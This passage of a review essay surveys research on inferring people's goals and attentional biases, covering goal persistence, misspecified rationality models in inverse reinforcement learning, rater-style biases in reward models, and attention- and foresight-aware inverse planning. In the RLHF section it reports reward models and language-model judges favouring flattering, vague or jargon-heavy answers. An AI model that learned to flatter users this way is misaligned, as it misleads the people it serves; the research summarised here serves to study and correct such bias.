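These explanations could all be true, but they make different predictions about the driver. If sunk costs keep her going, she should be more stubborn the more time and petrol she has used. If momentum does, her persistence should depend on her speed and the fraction of the trip she has completed, so a traffic jam should make her more willing to stop. If she is avoiding mental effort, she should switch more readily to another office down the road than to a café that would require her to rearrange her morning. If having a goal is its own reward, she should be reluctant to change plans even before she leaves the drive. And if her attention has narrowed, she may never notice the café.

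Sunk costs can't be the full explanation, because people persisted in the card game even though they would have lost nothing by switching. The evidence for momentum is the most precise, but all of it comes from variants of one game. The evidence on mental effort is the least direct.

### Sticking with a method

In their review *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2025) doubt that the effort of switching fully explains why people persist with a goal, because people can be flexible about how they reach a goal while being rigid about the goal itself. For example, a woman who has planned to make lasagne and finds that her usual shop has no pasta sheets may drive to another shop without considering a different recipe.

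People can be rigid about their methods too. In research that Columbia Business School describes, Elizabeth Friedman, Guy Voichek and Ravi Dhar paid people small amounts to rearrange letters into words. After the first attempt, participants could switch to the easier task of saying which of two words was shorter, which paid slightly more. Those who had set themselves an earnings goal were less likely to switch. They also earned less, according to Imperial College London's *Why your business goals are holding your team back*, because progress with the first method had made it seem more effective. The researchers found the same pattern in 12 further studies, some on healthy eating and investing, and it was stronger when the goal was a number.

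The lasagne cook changed shops because her first shop had let her down, whereas the people solving word puzzles had a method that still worked when something better came along. This resembles the difference between frustration and temptation in the fishing game. People may generally respond faster when their current course fails than when another would be better.

People were much more likely to switch methods, even if they had already made progress, when Friedman and her colleagues reminded them to consider the advantages of both. The reminder did not make the second method any better, so many of them had probably never compared the two properly.

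### The case for stubborn goals

Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue that persistence looks irrational mainly because researchers judge it within a single task. They think it is useful over a lifetime for several reasons.

Sticking with a goal saves effort. If a cook settles on lasagne in the morning, she can ignore other recipes and restaurants for the rest of the day. She can choose the dish by a rule of thumb and keep her careful planning for the shopping. Other people can also plan around her choice. Her housemate can pick up the pasta sheets on the way home, which would be a waste if the cook changed her mind at five o'clock.

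Relying on momentum may similarly save effort, since people only have to remember how things have been going. When Aenugu and O'Doherty simulated games in which the odds drifted slowly, relying on momentum did almost as well as planning ahead. It did worse than planning ahead when the odds reversed suddenly, as they did in the experiments.

Persistence can also protect people from temptation, such as the pull of the doughnut shop that Evans and colleagues modelled with hyperbolic discounting. In this model, a reward of size A that is D days away is worth

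V = A / (1 + kD)

to a person now, where k measures how impatient she is. Suppose k is 1, and she can have either 50 on a certain day or 100 three days later.

| Days until the smaller reward | Value of 50 | Value of 100, three days later |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 0 | 50 | 25 |

Ten days before the smaller reward, she prefers to wait for the 100. Two days before it, she is indifferent, and once the 50 is available, she values it twice as much as the 100. Her preference reverses, even though the rewards and the time between them stay the same, because value in the formula falls steeply over the first few days and slowly after that. If each extra day reduced a reward's value by the same percentage, she would make the same choice however far away the rewards were.

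Commitment can help a person who chose the 100 ten days in advance stick with it when the 50 briefly seems better. If commitment adds more than 25 to the value of her chosen goal, or stops her from noticing the 50, she waits and receives the 100. In the fishing game, a similar bonus for the current catch makes her keep pursuing crab for too long.

Some evidence suggests that people use goals in this way. In *Self-set Goals are Effective Self-Regulation Tools Despite Goal Revision*, Kaiser, Koch and Nafziger asked people to set a goal for an online task either a few days beforehand or just as they started. People who set goals in advance set higher ones and did more work, even though they could lower the goal on the day.

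The last benefit is motivation. People take up football to stay healthy or see their friends, but during a game they want to score, and they decide where to run with that in mind. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly suggest that concrete goals like this provide their own reward when the real benefits are too distant or abstract to guide each step. The disadvantage is that people may keep pursuing the goal after it stops serving the purpose they chose it for.

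This account is plausible, but it can explain almost any act of stubbornness after the fact. It would be more convincing if people were more committed when commitment is more useful, for example when they expect temptation or when comparing the alternatives takes much effort. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly leave that question to future research. They also cite a meta-analysis in which people who find it easier to let go of goals report less stress and better wellbeing. Many people may therefore be more stubborn than is good for them. Among people at risk of depression, however, letting go was associated with more depressive symptoms.

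Useful persistence must also allow people to abandon a goal. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly propose that people compare their current goal with a stored standard, such as the progress they would normally expect, rather than with every alternative. Animals seem to do something similar when they leave a feeding place once it yields less than the average for the area. A person who does this would notice when their goal is failing but overlook better ones, much as the players in the fishing game did.

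### What persistence tells an observer

An observer who assumes the driver is nearly rational will see her pass the café and overestimate how much she wants to be at the office. He would learn more by comparing what she does before and after she commits to the trip. If she stays home whenever she learns before leaving that the meeting is online, but keeps driving whenever she learns this halfway there, she probably cares more about finishing the trip than about being at the office.

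He should also be careful about what he infers from the options she passes up. Late in a journey, driving past a better alternative is weak evidence that she considered and rejected it. Carrying on after her own route has got worse is stronger evidence of a deliberate choice, because committed people stay more sensitive to problems with their own goal than to better alternatives. For the same reason, commitment is a better explanation for her missing a café than for her missing ice on her chosen road.

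Language models are a poor substitute for people when studying this persistence. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared several models with humans on a task that involved filling nets. GPT-5 abandoned goals even less readily than people did. Centaur, a model trained on human choices in psychology experiments, switched goals more often than the task required.

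An assistant can be sure what someone intends without knowing how committed they are to it. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) finds that current systems rarely distinguish intent from commitment. For example, a driver may have set her navigation for the office out of habit and be glad to hear about a café she could go to instead.

An observer can estimate her commitment correctly and still not know whether it is a mistake, because that depends on the period over which the observer judges it. That morning, she would have been better off in the café. But if the same stubbornness gets her to the gym in February and through the last year of a degree, it may be a good policy that sometimes loses her an hour. An assistant that has only watched her drive to work can't know whether her stubbornness helps her elsewhere, so it has little basis for deciding whether to talk her out of it.

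## What goes wrong when a system assumes people are nearly rational?

Systems that infer goals usually assume Boltzmann rationality, which allows for random errors but not for biases such as overlooking ice or sticking with a goal too long.

### Nine trips in ten

Under this assumption, the probability that a person takes action a is

P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a))

where Q(a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes a now and chooses well afterwards. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the values of exp(βQ) for all her options have to be scaled to add up to 1. The number β, called the rationality parameter, sets how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to choosing perfectly. If one route is worth 1 unit more than another, she takes it 73% of the time when β is 1 and 99% of the time when β is 5.

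To infer what she wants, a system runs the formula backwards. With two routes, it becomes

P(ice) / P(safe road) = exp(β(Q(ice) − Q(safe road)))

Suppose the driver takes the icy shortcut on 9 trips out of 10. The ratio on the left is then 9, and with β = 1 the difference in value is ln 9, or about 2.2. The system infers that she values the icy shortcut 2.2 units above the safe road, though she has never noticed the ice.

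On Banerjee and colleagues' simulated road, steering round the patch loses the driver two or three points, so 2.2 is roughly what the short way would save her if there were no ice. She thinks there is none, but the system accounts for the ice and assumes she does too. With a parked car beside the patch, crossing is nearly 40 points worse than going round, and a Boltzmann-rational driver with β = 1 would do it less than once in a million billion trips. The system can only fit her nine crossings by changing its estimate of what she wants, for example by inferring that she gets about 40 points' worth of pleasure from driving on ice.

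Changing β doesn't help. The inferred advantage is 1.1 if β is 2 and 4.4 if β is 0.5, but it favours the ice for every positive β. More data makes things worse:

| Trips | Icy crossings | Inferred advantage of the ice | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 2.2 | 0.1 to 4.3 |
| 100 | 90 | 2.2 | 1.5 to 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 2.2 | 2.0 to 2.4 |

The range narrows around 2.2, while the true figure is close to −40.

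### The bias does less harm than the assumption

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) is an early systematic test of how such mistakes affect inference. It uses simulated people because a real person's true reward function is unknown, so there is nothing to check the inferred one against.

A rational planner values a situation by finding the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. This rule is the Bellman equation, and Chan and colleagues simulated biased people by changing one part of it at a time. For example, changing the probabilities produces someone who overestimates her control over events, and stopping the sum after a few steps produces someone short-sighted. An observer then watched each person act in 20 small random worlds and had to identify her reward function from 64 candidates.

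When an observer knew exactly which bias a person had, the observer often learned more from that person than from a perfectly rational one. This was true of every type of bias tested except one modelled on loss aversion, though only at some strengths of each bias.

A short-sighted person's choices can reveal more about what she wants than a far-sighted person's. Chan and colleagues model a person on a small frozen lake with holes in it and two rewards, a large one further away and a small one nearby. A far-sighted person always makes a detour round a hole to reach the large reward, so an observer can't tell from her path whether the small one is worth 1 point or 0 to her. Someone who plans only five steps ahead goes for the small reward if it is worth anything to her, so an observer who knows how far ahead she plans can infer its value from her path.

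When a person walks to a nearby reward instead of a distant one, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that she values the two about equally, because his model predicts that she would pass up the nearby reward if it were much smaller. But if she looks at most four steps ahead, she never considered the distant reward, so her choice doesn't show how much she values it.

Chan and colleagues found the same thing in a simulation of a driver merging between two slower cars. An observer tried to infer which of four possible values described how much she cared about speed. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged in much the same way whatever the value, so the observer learned almost nothing. When she planned three steps ahead, she went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and the observer's typical probability for the true value rose from 0.25, the same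 as guessing, to about 0.5.

The driver on the icy road could be informative in this way too. A fully alert driver goes round the ice whether saving time is worth one point to her or thirty, so her route reveals little about how much of a hurry she is in. If an assistant knows that a driver doesn't notice ice, it can treat her choice of the short way as evidence that she wants to save time, but not as evidence about her attitude to ice.

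Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did far more damage than any of the biases. An observer who made this assumption could end up worse off than if he had ignored the person's behaviour and kept his initial guesses. Chan and colleagues' scoring rule penalises confident errors heavily, so part of this damage comes from overconfidence, as in the thousand-trip row of the table.

The observer's model of the bias doesn't have to be exact. In many cases, the observer did much better than with the Boltzmann assumption when it had the right type of bias but the wrong strength. It also did better when it confused two forms of short-sightedness: ignoring everything beyond a few steps and discounting the future too steeply. But it needed a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one, and real people have several biases at once, some of which nobody has described.

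### How wrong can the model be?

Since no model of human behavior will be exactly right, it would help to know which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out mathematically for an observer with unlimited data.

If the observer only needs to find the best policy for the driver, the Boltzmann model is fairly forgiving. It is guaranteed to give the right answer if the action a person takes most often in each situation is the best one for her, however she distributes her mistakes among the others. The guarantee doesn't apply to the driver, because she most often crosses the ice when she reaches it.

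Sometimes the observer needs a correct ranking of every policy, for example to choose among the remaining roads when the best one is closed. A model that assumes people are nearly rational still gives the correct ranking if only β is wrong, but any other error can make the ranking incorrect. Assuming that people are perfectly optimal is worse, because any error in that model can stop the observer from identifying even the best policy.

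None of the standard models is guaranteed to give the right answer if the observer is wrong about how steeply the person discounts the future or what she expects her actions to cause. When she overlooks the ice, she misjudges outcomes by planning as if the chance of slipping were zero, while the system assumes she plans with a 0.4 chance.

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a slightly wrong model can give a very wrong answer. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1. An arbitrarily small error about discounting or outcomes can lead to a distance of about 0.5, at which the two reward functions are almost unrelated.

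A tiny error in the discount rate can have a large effect. A reward function might give a person a large reward whenever she enters a square and take it back, adjusted for discounting, when she leaves. With the right discount rate, the two cancel, so they don't affect what she does and an observer can't rule them out. If the rate is slightly wrong, a small fraction of the reward is left over, and if the reward is large enough, that remainder outweighs everything else she wants.

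Probably no driver has a reward function like this. Skalse and Abate accept that an observer might avoid some of these results by considering only plausible reward functions, but the observer then has to be sure that the true one is among them.

Skalse and Abate also proved that two people can behave almost identically and have opposite preferences. In a longer article that brings this work together, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they note that the proof depends on people who are nearly indifferent between all their options, and that such people are probably rare. A mistake about their preferences would also do them little harm, so the results on discounting and outcomes are more worrying.

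Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too show that a small bias can ruin the inference, but only by constructing one that affects exactly the actions the observer happens to see. Under a further condition, they prove that

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average gap between assumed and actual behaviour

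where c is a positive constant that depends on the people and the model. Roughly, the condition is that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never turns her towards vanilla. When it holds, a better human model lowers the limit on how wrong the inferred reward can be.

Hong and colleagues tested this with ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers made their human model more like the players' behaviour, the inferred reward steadily became more accurate. This was an easy case, though, because the only unknown in the reward was the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate object that nobody has shown how often the condition holds, and that the proof assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which real data rarely provide.

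The two sets of results are compatible, since Skalse and Abate study the worst case and Hong and colleagues study the average case under favourable conditions. Neither gives a reason to expect a small error for the driver. In Hong and colleagues' formula, the gap is zero when the model predicts the driver's behaviour perfectly, and about 0.04 if it predicts that she crosses on 80% of trips when she crosses on 90%. For a Boltzmann model with her true rewards and β = 1, the gap is over 30, so the formula allows a very large error.

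### Raters' habits in language models

Developers use the same formula when they train language models on raters' choices between pairs of answers. They fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score r, so that

P(rater picks answer 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset behind many leading open reward models. When only one of the two answers contained a list, raters chose the answer with the list 65.5% of the time. With β = 1, the formula turns that into a bonus of about 0.64 for lists. Some of the bonus may be deserved, because lists can be easier to read and the answers that contained them may have been better in other ways. But training pushes the language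 model towards the highest score, so a mild preference among raters could lead the model to put a list in nearly every answer.

To isolate the effect of style, Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to be longer, vaguer, more list-like, more flattering or heavier in jargon, changing as little else as they could. They then compared the choices of reward models and of language models acting as judges with the majority view of three people. The models disagreed with the people in 39.4% of cases. On average, the people slightly disliked these features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), whereas a strong reward model favoured them (+0.36).

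Jargon is the clearest case of reward models magnifying a bias in their training data. Raters chose the answer with jargon only 54.4% of the time when the other had none, yet reward models disagreed with people about jargon more than half the time. They disagreed much less about lists, which people also liked. The strength of a bias in the raters' choices is therefore a poor guide to how badly a model will exaggerate it.

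Bharadwaj and colleagues partly corrected this by adding comparisons that ranked a good answer above one whose style they had deliberately made worse. Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, mostly because the models' bias toward vagueness and jargon weakened. Disagreement rose slightly for lists and flattery.

Raters' choices also depend on what they believe about the system they are training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long one inland. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly should prefer the cliff road, but if it drives worse than she thinks, her choice trains it to take that road and go off the edge.

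In an experiment by Dandekar and colleagues, some participants first watched a simulated car drive well, and others watched it drift across lanes and crash. All of them then chose between faster and more cautious driving in 15 pairs of videos. Those who had seen the crashes chose caution more often (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no such video. The researchers also kept only the answers that participants were extremely confident about. The study is reasonable evidence that beliefs can affect ratings, but it doesn't show how much they affect ratings of written answers, where raters may have little idea what the model will later be able to do.

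### Giving each comparison its own β

Horter and colleagues try to keep raters' biases out of the reward model by trusting some comparisons less than others. One of their examples is Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem. After reading that Linda studied philosophy and cares about discrimination, most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

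In the method of Horter and colleagues, a second language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the rater's chosen answer reflects a bias. The comparison then gets its own rationality parameter,

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. If β is close to 0, the formula for raters predicts a choice near 50:50 whatever the scores are, so the comparison has little influence on them. The judge looks at the answer the rater chose as well as the question. A rater who gets the Linda problem right therefore keeps a high β, even though the question is one that misleads people.

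If three raters choose the biased answer and one chooses the correct one, the biased answer scores higher when all four have the same β. The correct answer scores higher only if the β of the rater who chose it is more than three times that of the others. Lowering β for everyone only changes the scale of the scores, which is why Skalse and Abate could prove that a wrong β does not change the ranking. For the same reason, no single value of β can remove a bias.

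Experiments by Horter and colleagues support this. They used two collections of questions that tempt people into known biases: BRU, with 205 questions on 8 biases, and CogBias, with about 30,000 test cases on some 30. They made the biased answer win three out of four comparisons. On CogBias, the original language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time. Training with a fixed β lowered this to about 1.7% for all four values they tried, while training with a separate β for each comparison raised it to 67.6%. On BRU, using separate βs also beat every fixed β, but with only 21 test questions, the improvement over the original model could have been due to chance.

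These raters were simulated, and they made exactly the kinds of errors the judge was looking for. The questions also had correct answers, so the researchers could check the judge on 20 examples of each bias and reverse its verdicts where it was consistently wrong. Whether an answer has too much jargon is less clear-cut.

The method also depends heavily on how well the judge recognises each bias. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, accuracy was at most 1 point higher. A judge may well miss biases that it shares with raters or has more strongly than they do. When Bharadwaj and colleagues tested language models as judges, the models chose the more flattering answer roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

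Even a perfect judge would only tell the system which choices to discount. If an assistant discounted every trip on which the driver overlooked the ice, it would no longer infer that she likes ice, but it would also lose most of its evidence about how much she values a short journey. To keep that evidence, it needs to model what she notices.

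## Can a system estimate a person's attentional biases from their actions?

People rarely know what they fail to notice, so a driver who overlooks ice can't tell her assistant about it. The assistant has to infer what she overlooks from how she drives. Banerjee and colleagues call this problem *attention-aware inverse planning*. Their method starts from value-guided construal, in which a person chooses what to attend to by weighing the quality of her plan against the effort of attention. The method then adds a standing bias to that choice.

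### Adding a bias to the choice of construal

In the simulated world with the icy road, the bias attached to a construal C is

H(C) = λ₁n₁ + λ₂n₂ + λ₃n₃

where n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of ice patches, traffic cones and parked cars in the construal. Each λ is a weight, measured in the same points as the rewards. A negative weight means that the driver tends to ignore that kind of object, and a positive one means that she tends to notice it. She then plans with construal C with probability

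P(C) ∝ exp(VOR(C) + H(C))

Here VOR is the value of representation, as in the original theory. The bias affects only which construal she uses.

In an invented example, planning without the ice has a VOR of 70 and planning with it has a VOR of 79. If her weight for ice is 0, the odds that she includes the ice are e⁹ to 1, or about 8,100 to 1, so she almost always goes round it. If her weight is −10 and the ice is just as dangerous, the construal with the ice scores 79 − 10 = 69 and the one without it scores 70. The odds fall to e⁻¹, or about 0.37 to 1, so she has a 27% chance of attending to the ice on each trip.

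Banerjee and colleagues show the same thing on a road with two icy patches. A simulated driver with a weight of −10 crosses the first patch and avoids the second. With a weight of −100, it crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars.

### Working back to the weights

An observer sees the driver's path but not her construal, so he has to consider every construal she might have had:

P(path | λ) = Σ P(path | C) × P(C | λ)

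The sum runs over all possible construals. For each one, the observer calculates how likely her moves would be if she followed the best plan for that construal, and multiplies this by the probability that she would use that construal, given her weights. He then looks for the weights that make the drives he has seen most probable. These weights are the maximum-likelihood estimate.

Suppose the driver in the invented example always goes round the ice when she includes it in her construal and always crosses it when she doesn't. If she crosses on nine trips out of ten, the best estimate is that she attends to the ice 10% of the time. The odds that she attends to it are then 1 to 9, and ln(1/9) is about −2.2, so her weight for ice, λ, must satisfy 9 + λ ≈ −2.2, which makes λ about −11.2. An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality would infer from the same nine trips that she likes the icy route.

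Some trips add nothing to the estimate of her weight for ice. If she has seen a cone blocking the short way, she goes round whether or not she has noticed the ice behind it, so both construals predict the same path.

The estimate is useful because an assistant could use it to predict whether a driver will notice ice on a road she has never driven. One with a weight of −11.2 should usually notice ice when noticing it is worth more than about 11 points to her, and usually miss it otherwise.

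### High stakes can hide a bias

The same formula makes some biases very hard to detect. The table gives the probability that the driver attends to the ice on each of two roads. Noticing the ice is worth 9 points on the first road, as in the invented example, and 40 on the second, which is roughly its value when a car is parked beside the ice.

| Weight for ice | Noticing is worth 9 points | Noticing is worth 40 points |
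|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| −5 | 98% | over 99.99% |
| −10 | 27% | over 99.99% |
| −30 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |
| −40 | under 0.01% | 50% |
| −50 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

On the second road, a driver with a weight of −30 goes around the ice as reliably as an unbiased driver because the stakes outweigh her bias, so an observer could watch both for years without telling them apart. On the first road, he could distinguish the two drivers in a few trips, but he couldn't tell a weight of −30 from one of −50. He learns most on roads where the stakes are about as large as the bias.

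In their first experiment, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers, each with three weights, for ice, cones and parked cars, drawn at random between −50 and 50. Each driver drove 25 small roads five times, and the researchers estimated all three weights together from each driver's 125 paths. The estimates for ice and cones were good over a range of values, but those for parked cars were less accurate.

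A crash leaves the driver about 200 points worse off than arriving, so if a parked car is directly in her path, even a weight of −50 barely changes her chance of noticing it.

A bias that never changes what a driver does can't hurt her, but this is reassuring only if an object's danger helps determine whether people notice it, which may well be false. In Chen and colleagues' falling-ball experiment, people remembered the obstacles in the ball's way better than the ones that affected the result. Real drivers may overlook deadly ice about as easily as harmless ice. If so, a weight estimated on quiet roads would make an assistant far too confident about dangerous ones.

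The same difficulty arises with other mental limits. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) examines which tasks reveal how far ahead someone plans. Its simulated players planned one, two or three steps ahead. They clicked on the branches of a tree to uncover rewards, losing 1 point per click, and then chose a path. In trees with two levels, an observer who knew the exact model identified the right number of steps a third of the time, the same as guessing. With six levels, the observer was right 72% of the time.

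Dubey and colleagues therefore propose choosing the task by how much an observer can expect to learn from it. A carmaker could do this in a driving simulator by carefully varying how much is at stake at each patch of ice. An assistant in a real car can't choose the roads, and on most of them it would learn very little about how the driver responds to ice.

### Can a strange reward function do the same job?

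A system might be able to skip estimating attentional biases and use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Even if the method wrongly infers that the driver enjoys ice, it may still predict where she will go.

In their second experiment, Banerjee and colleagues found a road where this does not hold. They generated 100 drives by a simulated driver with weights of −10 for ice, 10 for cones and 0 for parked cars. To make the task easier for inverse reinforcement learning, they started it with the driver's true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and another for driving on ice between cones. It could also adjust how steeply the driver discounts the future, how sensitive she is to differences in value, and how often she moves at random.

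Even the best fit was poor. The original driver crossed two patches between the cones about equally often, while the fitted driver crossed the first and largely avoided the second. The fitted driver also drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A bonus can make ice attractive, but the fitted driver still plans around the risk of slipping, which the original driver was unaware of.

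Banerjee and colleagues chose this road to show that the failure can happen, so the result doesn't show how common it is. They also generated the drives with their own model of attention, so that model was bound to fit them well. A more flexible reward function, with a separate bonus for each square of the road, might have fit the drives more closely, but it couldn't be used to predict driving on other roads.

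### Twelve minutes of traffic

The third experiment used recordings of traffic on public roads, published by the self-driving car company Waymo. Banerjee and colleagues picked ten scenes in which one car had to merge, change lanes or give way. In a simulator, they replaced that car's driver with a policy already trained to drive well. The other vehicles moved as they had in the recordings.

The researchers made this driver inattentive by hiding every vehicle but one from it. In a highway scene, the driver went around a slower vehicle ahead when it could see all the traffic, and did nearly the same when it could see only that vehicle. When it could see only a vehicle behind it, the driver went straight on and crashed.

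How likely the driver was to attend to another vehicle depended on three weights, one each for how far to the side it was, how much its direction differed from the driver's own, and whether it was getting closer or moving away. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 215 drivers with different weights and reliably recovered the weights from 12 minutes of driving each, recorded as 80 nine-second drives. When they varied the amount of data from 1.5 to 75 minutes, the estimates stopped improving much after about 12 minutes.

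A real assistant would probably need far more than 12 minutes of driving. Those 12 minutes were spent merging and giving way, with eight drives through each of the ten scenes, and real drivers don't meet the same merge eight times. A commuter might take weeks to encounter as many informative moments.

The drivers also attended to exactly one vehicle at a time, which kept the calculation small. The ten scenes had 166 construals in total, and a single graphics processor took an hour to work out how well the driver did with each. If a driver could attend to any combination of vehicles, a scene with 15 vehicles would have 32,768 construals and take more than a week at the same speed. Better use of the hardware would shorten this, as Banerjee and colleagues point out, but the number of construals doubles with every vehicle added.

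The method also assumes that a driver picks one construal at the start and keeps it to the end, but the people in Chen and colleagues' analysis seem to have added obstacles as they planned. In the invented example, one construal has the driver going round the ice from the start and the other has her driving straight across it, so neither fits a driver who spots the ice late and swerves. The method therefore can't use a late swerve, even though it is very good evidence that she had missed the ice.

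The researchers also have to list the possible biases in advance. If a driver tends to overlook whatever is on her left, a system with weights only for ice, cones and parked cars will attribute her mistakes to the kinds of object that happened to be there. Rawat and Rust describe an approach by Hoiles and colleagues that needs no such list. It assumes that a person first decides how precisely to perceive her situation, given that precision takes effort, and then acts on what she perceives. The observer tests whether any reward function could make her choices the best ones under that assumption. This can show that the effort of paying attention is a possible explanation for her behaviour, but an assistant also needs to know what she is likely to miss.

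Most importantly, the observer in all three experiments knew what the driver wanted. An assistant usually has to infer a person's wants and biases together, which is much harder and sometimes impossible. Every driver was also simulated with the same model that the observer used to interpret the driving. The experiments therefore show that an observer can recover the weights if people choose construals as the model assumes. Banerjee and colleagues call validation on human behaviour an important next step.

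### What researchers have tried with human drivers

*Inferring Hidden Attentional States in Driving* (2026), published in *Human Factors*, describes an experiment in which 18 people drove in a realistic simulator and could also attend to a second task inside the car. A model used their glances, speed and pupil size to infer when they were distracted and how much each of them valued the second task compared with driving safely. It detected distraction better than a common rule based on glances of two seconds. Some drivers were very cautious, while others put more value on the second task even when they were highly distracted.

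*Inferring Hidden Attentional States in Driving* models inattention as a trade-off that the driver makes according to her own values. A driver who reads a message at the wheel because she cares about it isn't biased in the sense used here, even if reading it is very dangerous. A driver who looks straight at the ice without registering it is a different case, and her glances alone would suggest that she had seen it. The study also relied on much more than actions. A camera pointed at the driver's eyes may be the most practical way to track what she looks at, but 18 people in a simulator are too few to show how well this would work across the population.

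### Estimating how far ahead people look

Researchers have also built limits on foresight, as well as attention, into these methods. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) models a limit on how far ahead people look, which can change from moment to moment. The data came from 52 people who guided a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway.

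Their starting point is a standard method that trains two programs against each other. One tries to act like the participants. The other learns a reward function by trying to tell the participants' moves from the imitator's. Kim and colleagues trained four imitators that share one reward function but add it up over different distances: 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps for the pedestrians, and between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds for the drivers. Beyond that distance, each imitator relies on a learned estimate of how good its situation is. The model then mixes the four:

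P(a) = Σ w(h, s) × P(a | h)

Here P(a | h) is the probability that the imitator with foresight h takes action a, and w(h, s) is that imitator's share of the mix in situation s. The sum runs over the four values of h. Kim and colleagues fitted the shares to the participants' actions.

They tested the model on traffic situations held out of training. The table shows how often the action each method rated most likely was the one the participant took.

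| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed foresight for everyone | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| A mix that stays the same within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| A mix that changes with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Plain imitation, without a reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Limiting foresight clearly helped. For the pedestrians, most of the improvement came from having a limit at all, and letting the limit vary within an episode added only 3 percentage points. For the drivers, letting it vary added about 4 points, nearly half of the total gain.

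Plain imitation learns only which action people take in each situation, and it predicted single actions best. When Kim and colleagues let the programs play whole episodes, the model with changing foresight came closer to participants' behavior. On the highway, its rate of overtaking every car differed from each participant's by an average of 11.9 percentage points, against 14.1 for plain imitation. It was also slightly closer for the pedestrians (17.8 against 19.0), but those results overlapped between training runs.

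An assistant would need reliable estimates for individuals, and these are much weaker. On the highway, the model's foresight lengthened when a car was close ahead, and it lengthened more for people who described themselves as impulsive (a correlation of 0.29). But when Kim and colleagues retrained the model from a different random start, its new estimates of this shift agreed poorly with the old ones for the same people (0.17 to 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement). A carmaker that told drivers how far ahead they look might therefore have to revise what it told them after retraining the model.

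### Predicting biased choices with language models

Language models offer a way to predict biased choices without specifying any bias or mental limit. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) tested this with 1,648 people, who each talked to a chatbot and then made one choice between two options. Half of the choice problems concerned framing effects, in which the wording of the options changes what people choose, and half concerned status quo bias, the tendency to prefer an option because it is the current one. Before choosing, some people answered easy questions on topics such as their taste in music, while others had to compare several artists' fees and ratings and remember the details.

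After the harder conversation, two of the three framing effects were much stronger, while status quo bias stayed about the same. Pilli and Nallur then gave language models each person's age, sex and other background details, along with the conversation up to the choice, and asked the models to predict what the person would choose.

GPT-4.1 matched people best overall. It predicted 76% of choices in an investment problem and 72% in a budget problem, but only 53% in a choice between college jobs and 48% in a choice of restaurant, which is no better than chance. Access to the conversation improved accuracy on two problems, including a choice between public transport and a car, where it rose from 47% to 63%.

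The models also exaggerated the biases. Pilli and Nallur measured each bias on a scale from 0 to about 3.14, where the maximum means that everyone in one group picks an option and nobody in the other does. For the college jobs, after the easy conversation, people's status quo bias was 0.46 and GPT-4.1's was 2.78. Across the six problems and two kinds of conversation, GPT-4.1 showed a bias in all six cases where people did, but also in three of the six where they didn't. When Pilli and Nallur told it to be highly susceptible to biases, that rose from three to five. Newer models may not fix this, since GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1. With the plainest instructions, it was right about whether people were biased in only four of the twelve cases.

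In a final test, Pilli and Nallur replaced each person's replies in the conversation with random text, and the accuracy of the predictions hardly changed. The models relied mostly on the chatbot's side of the conversation, which shows what kind of task the person had just done, and made little use of the person's replies. A bank could reasonably use such a model to predict that customers are more easily swayed by wording after a page of arithmetic, but the model would be little help in judging whether a particular customer is.

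### What a good prediction leaves out

A model can predict people's choices well without working the way people do. Centaur, a language model trained on more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in psychology experiments, predicted behaviour better than the specialised models for each task. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that this approach leads to "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a similar argument and reports that Llama Maverick, another language model, predicted people's choices almost as well as Centaur.

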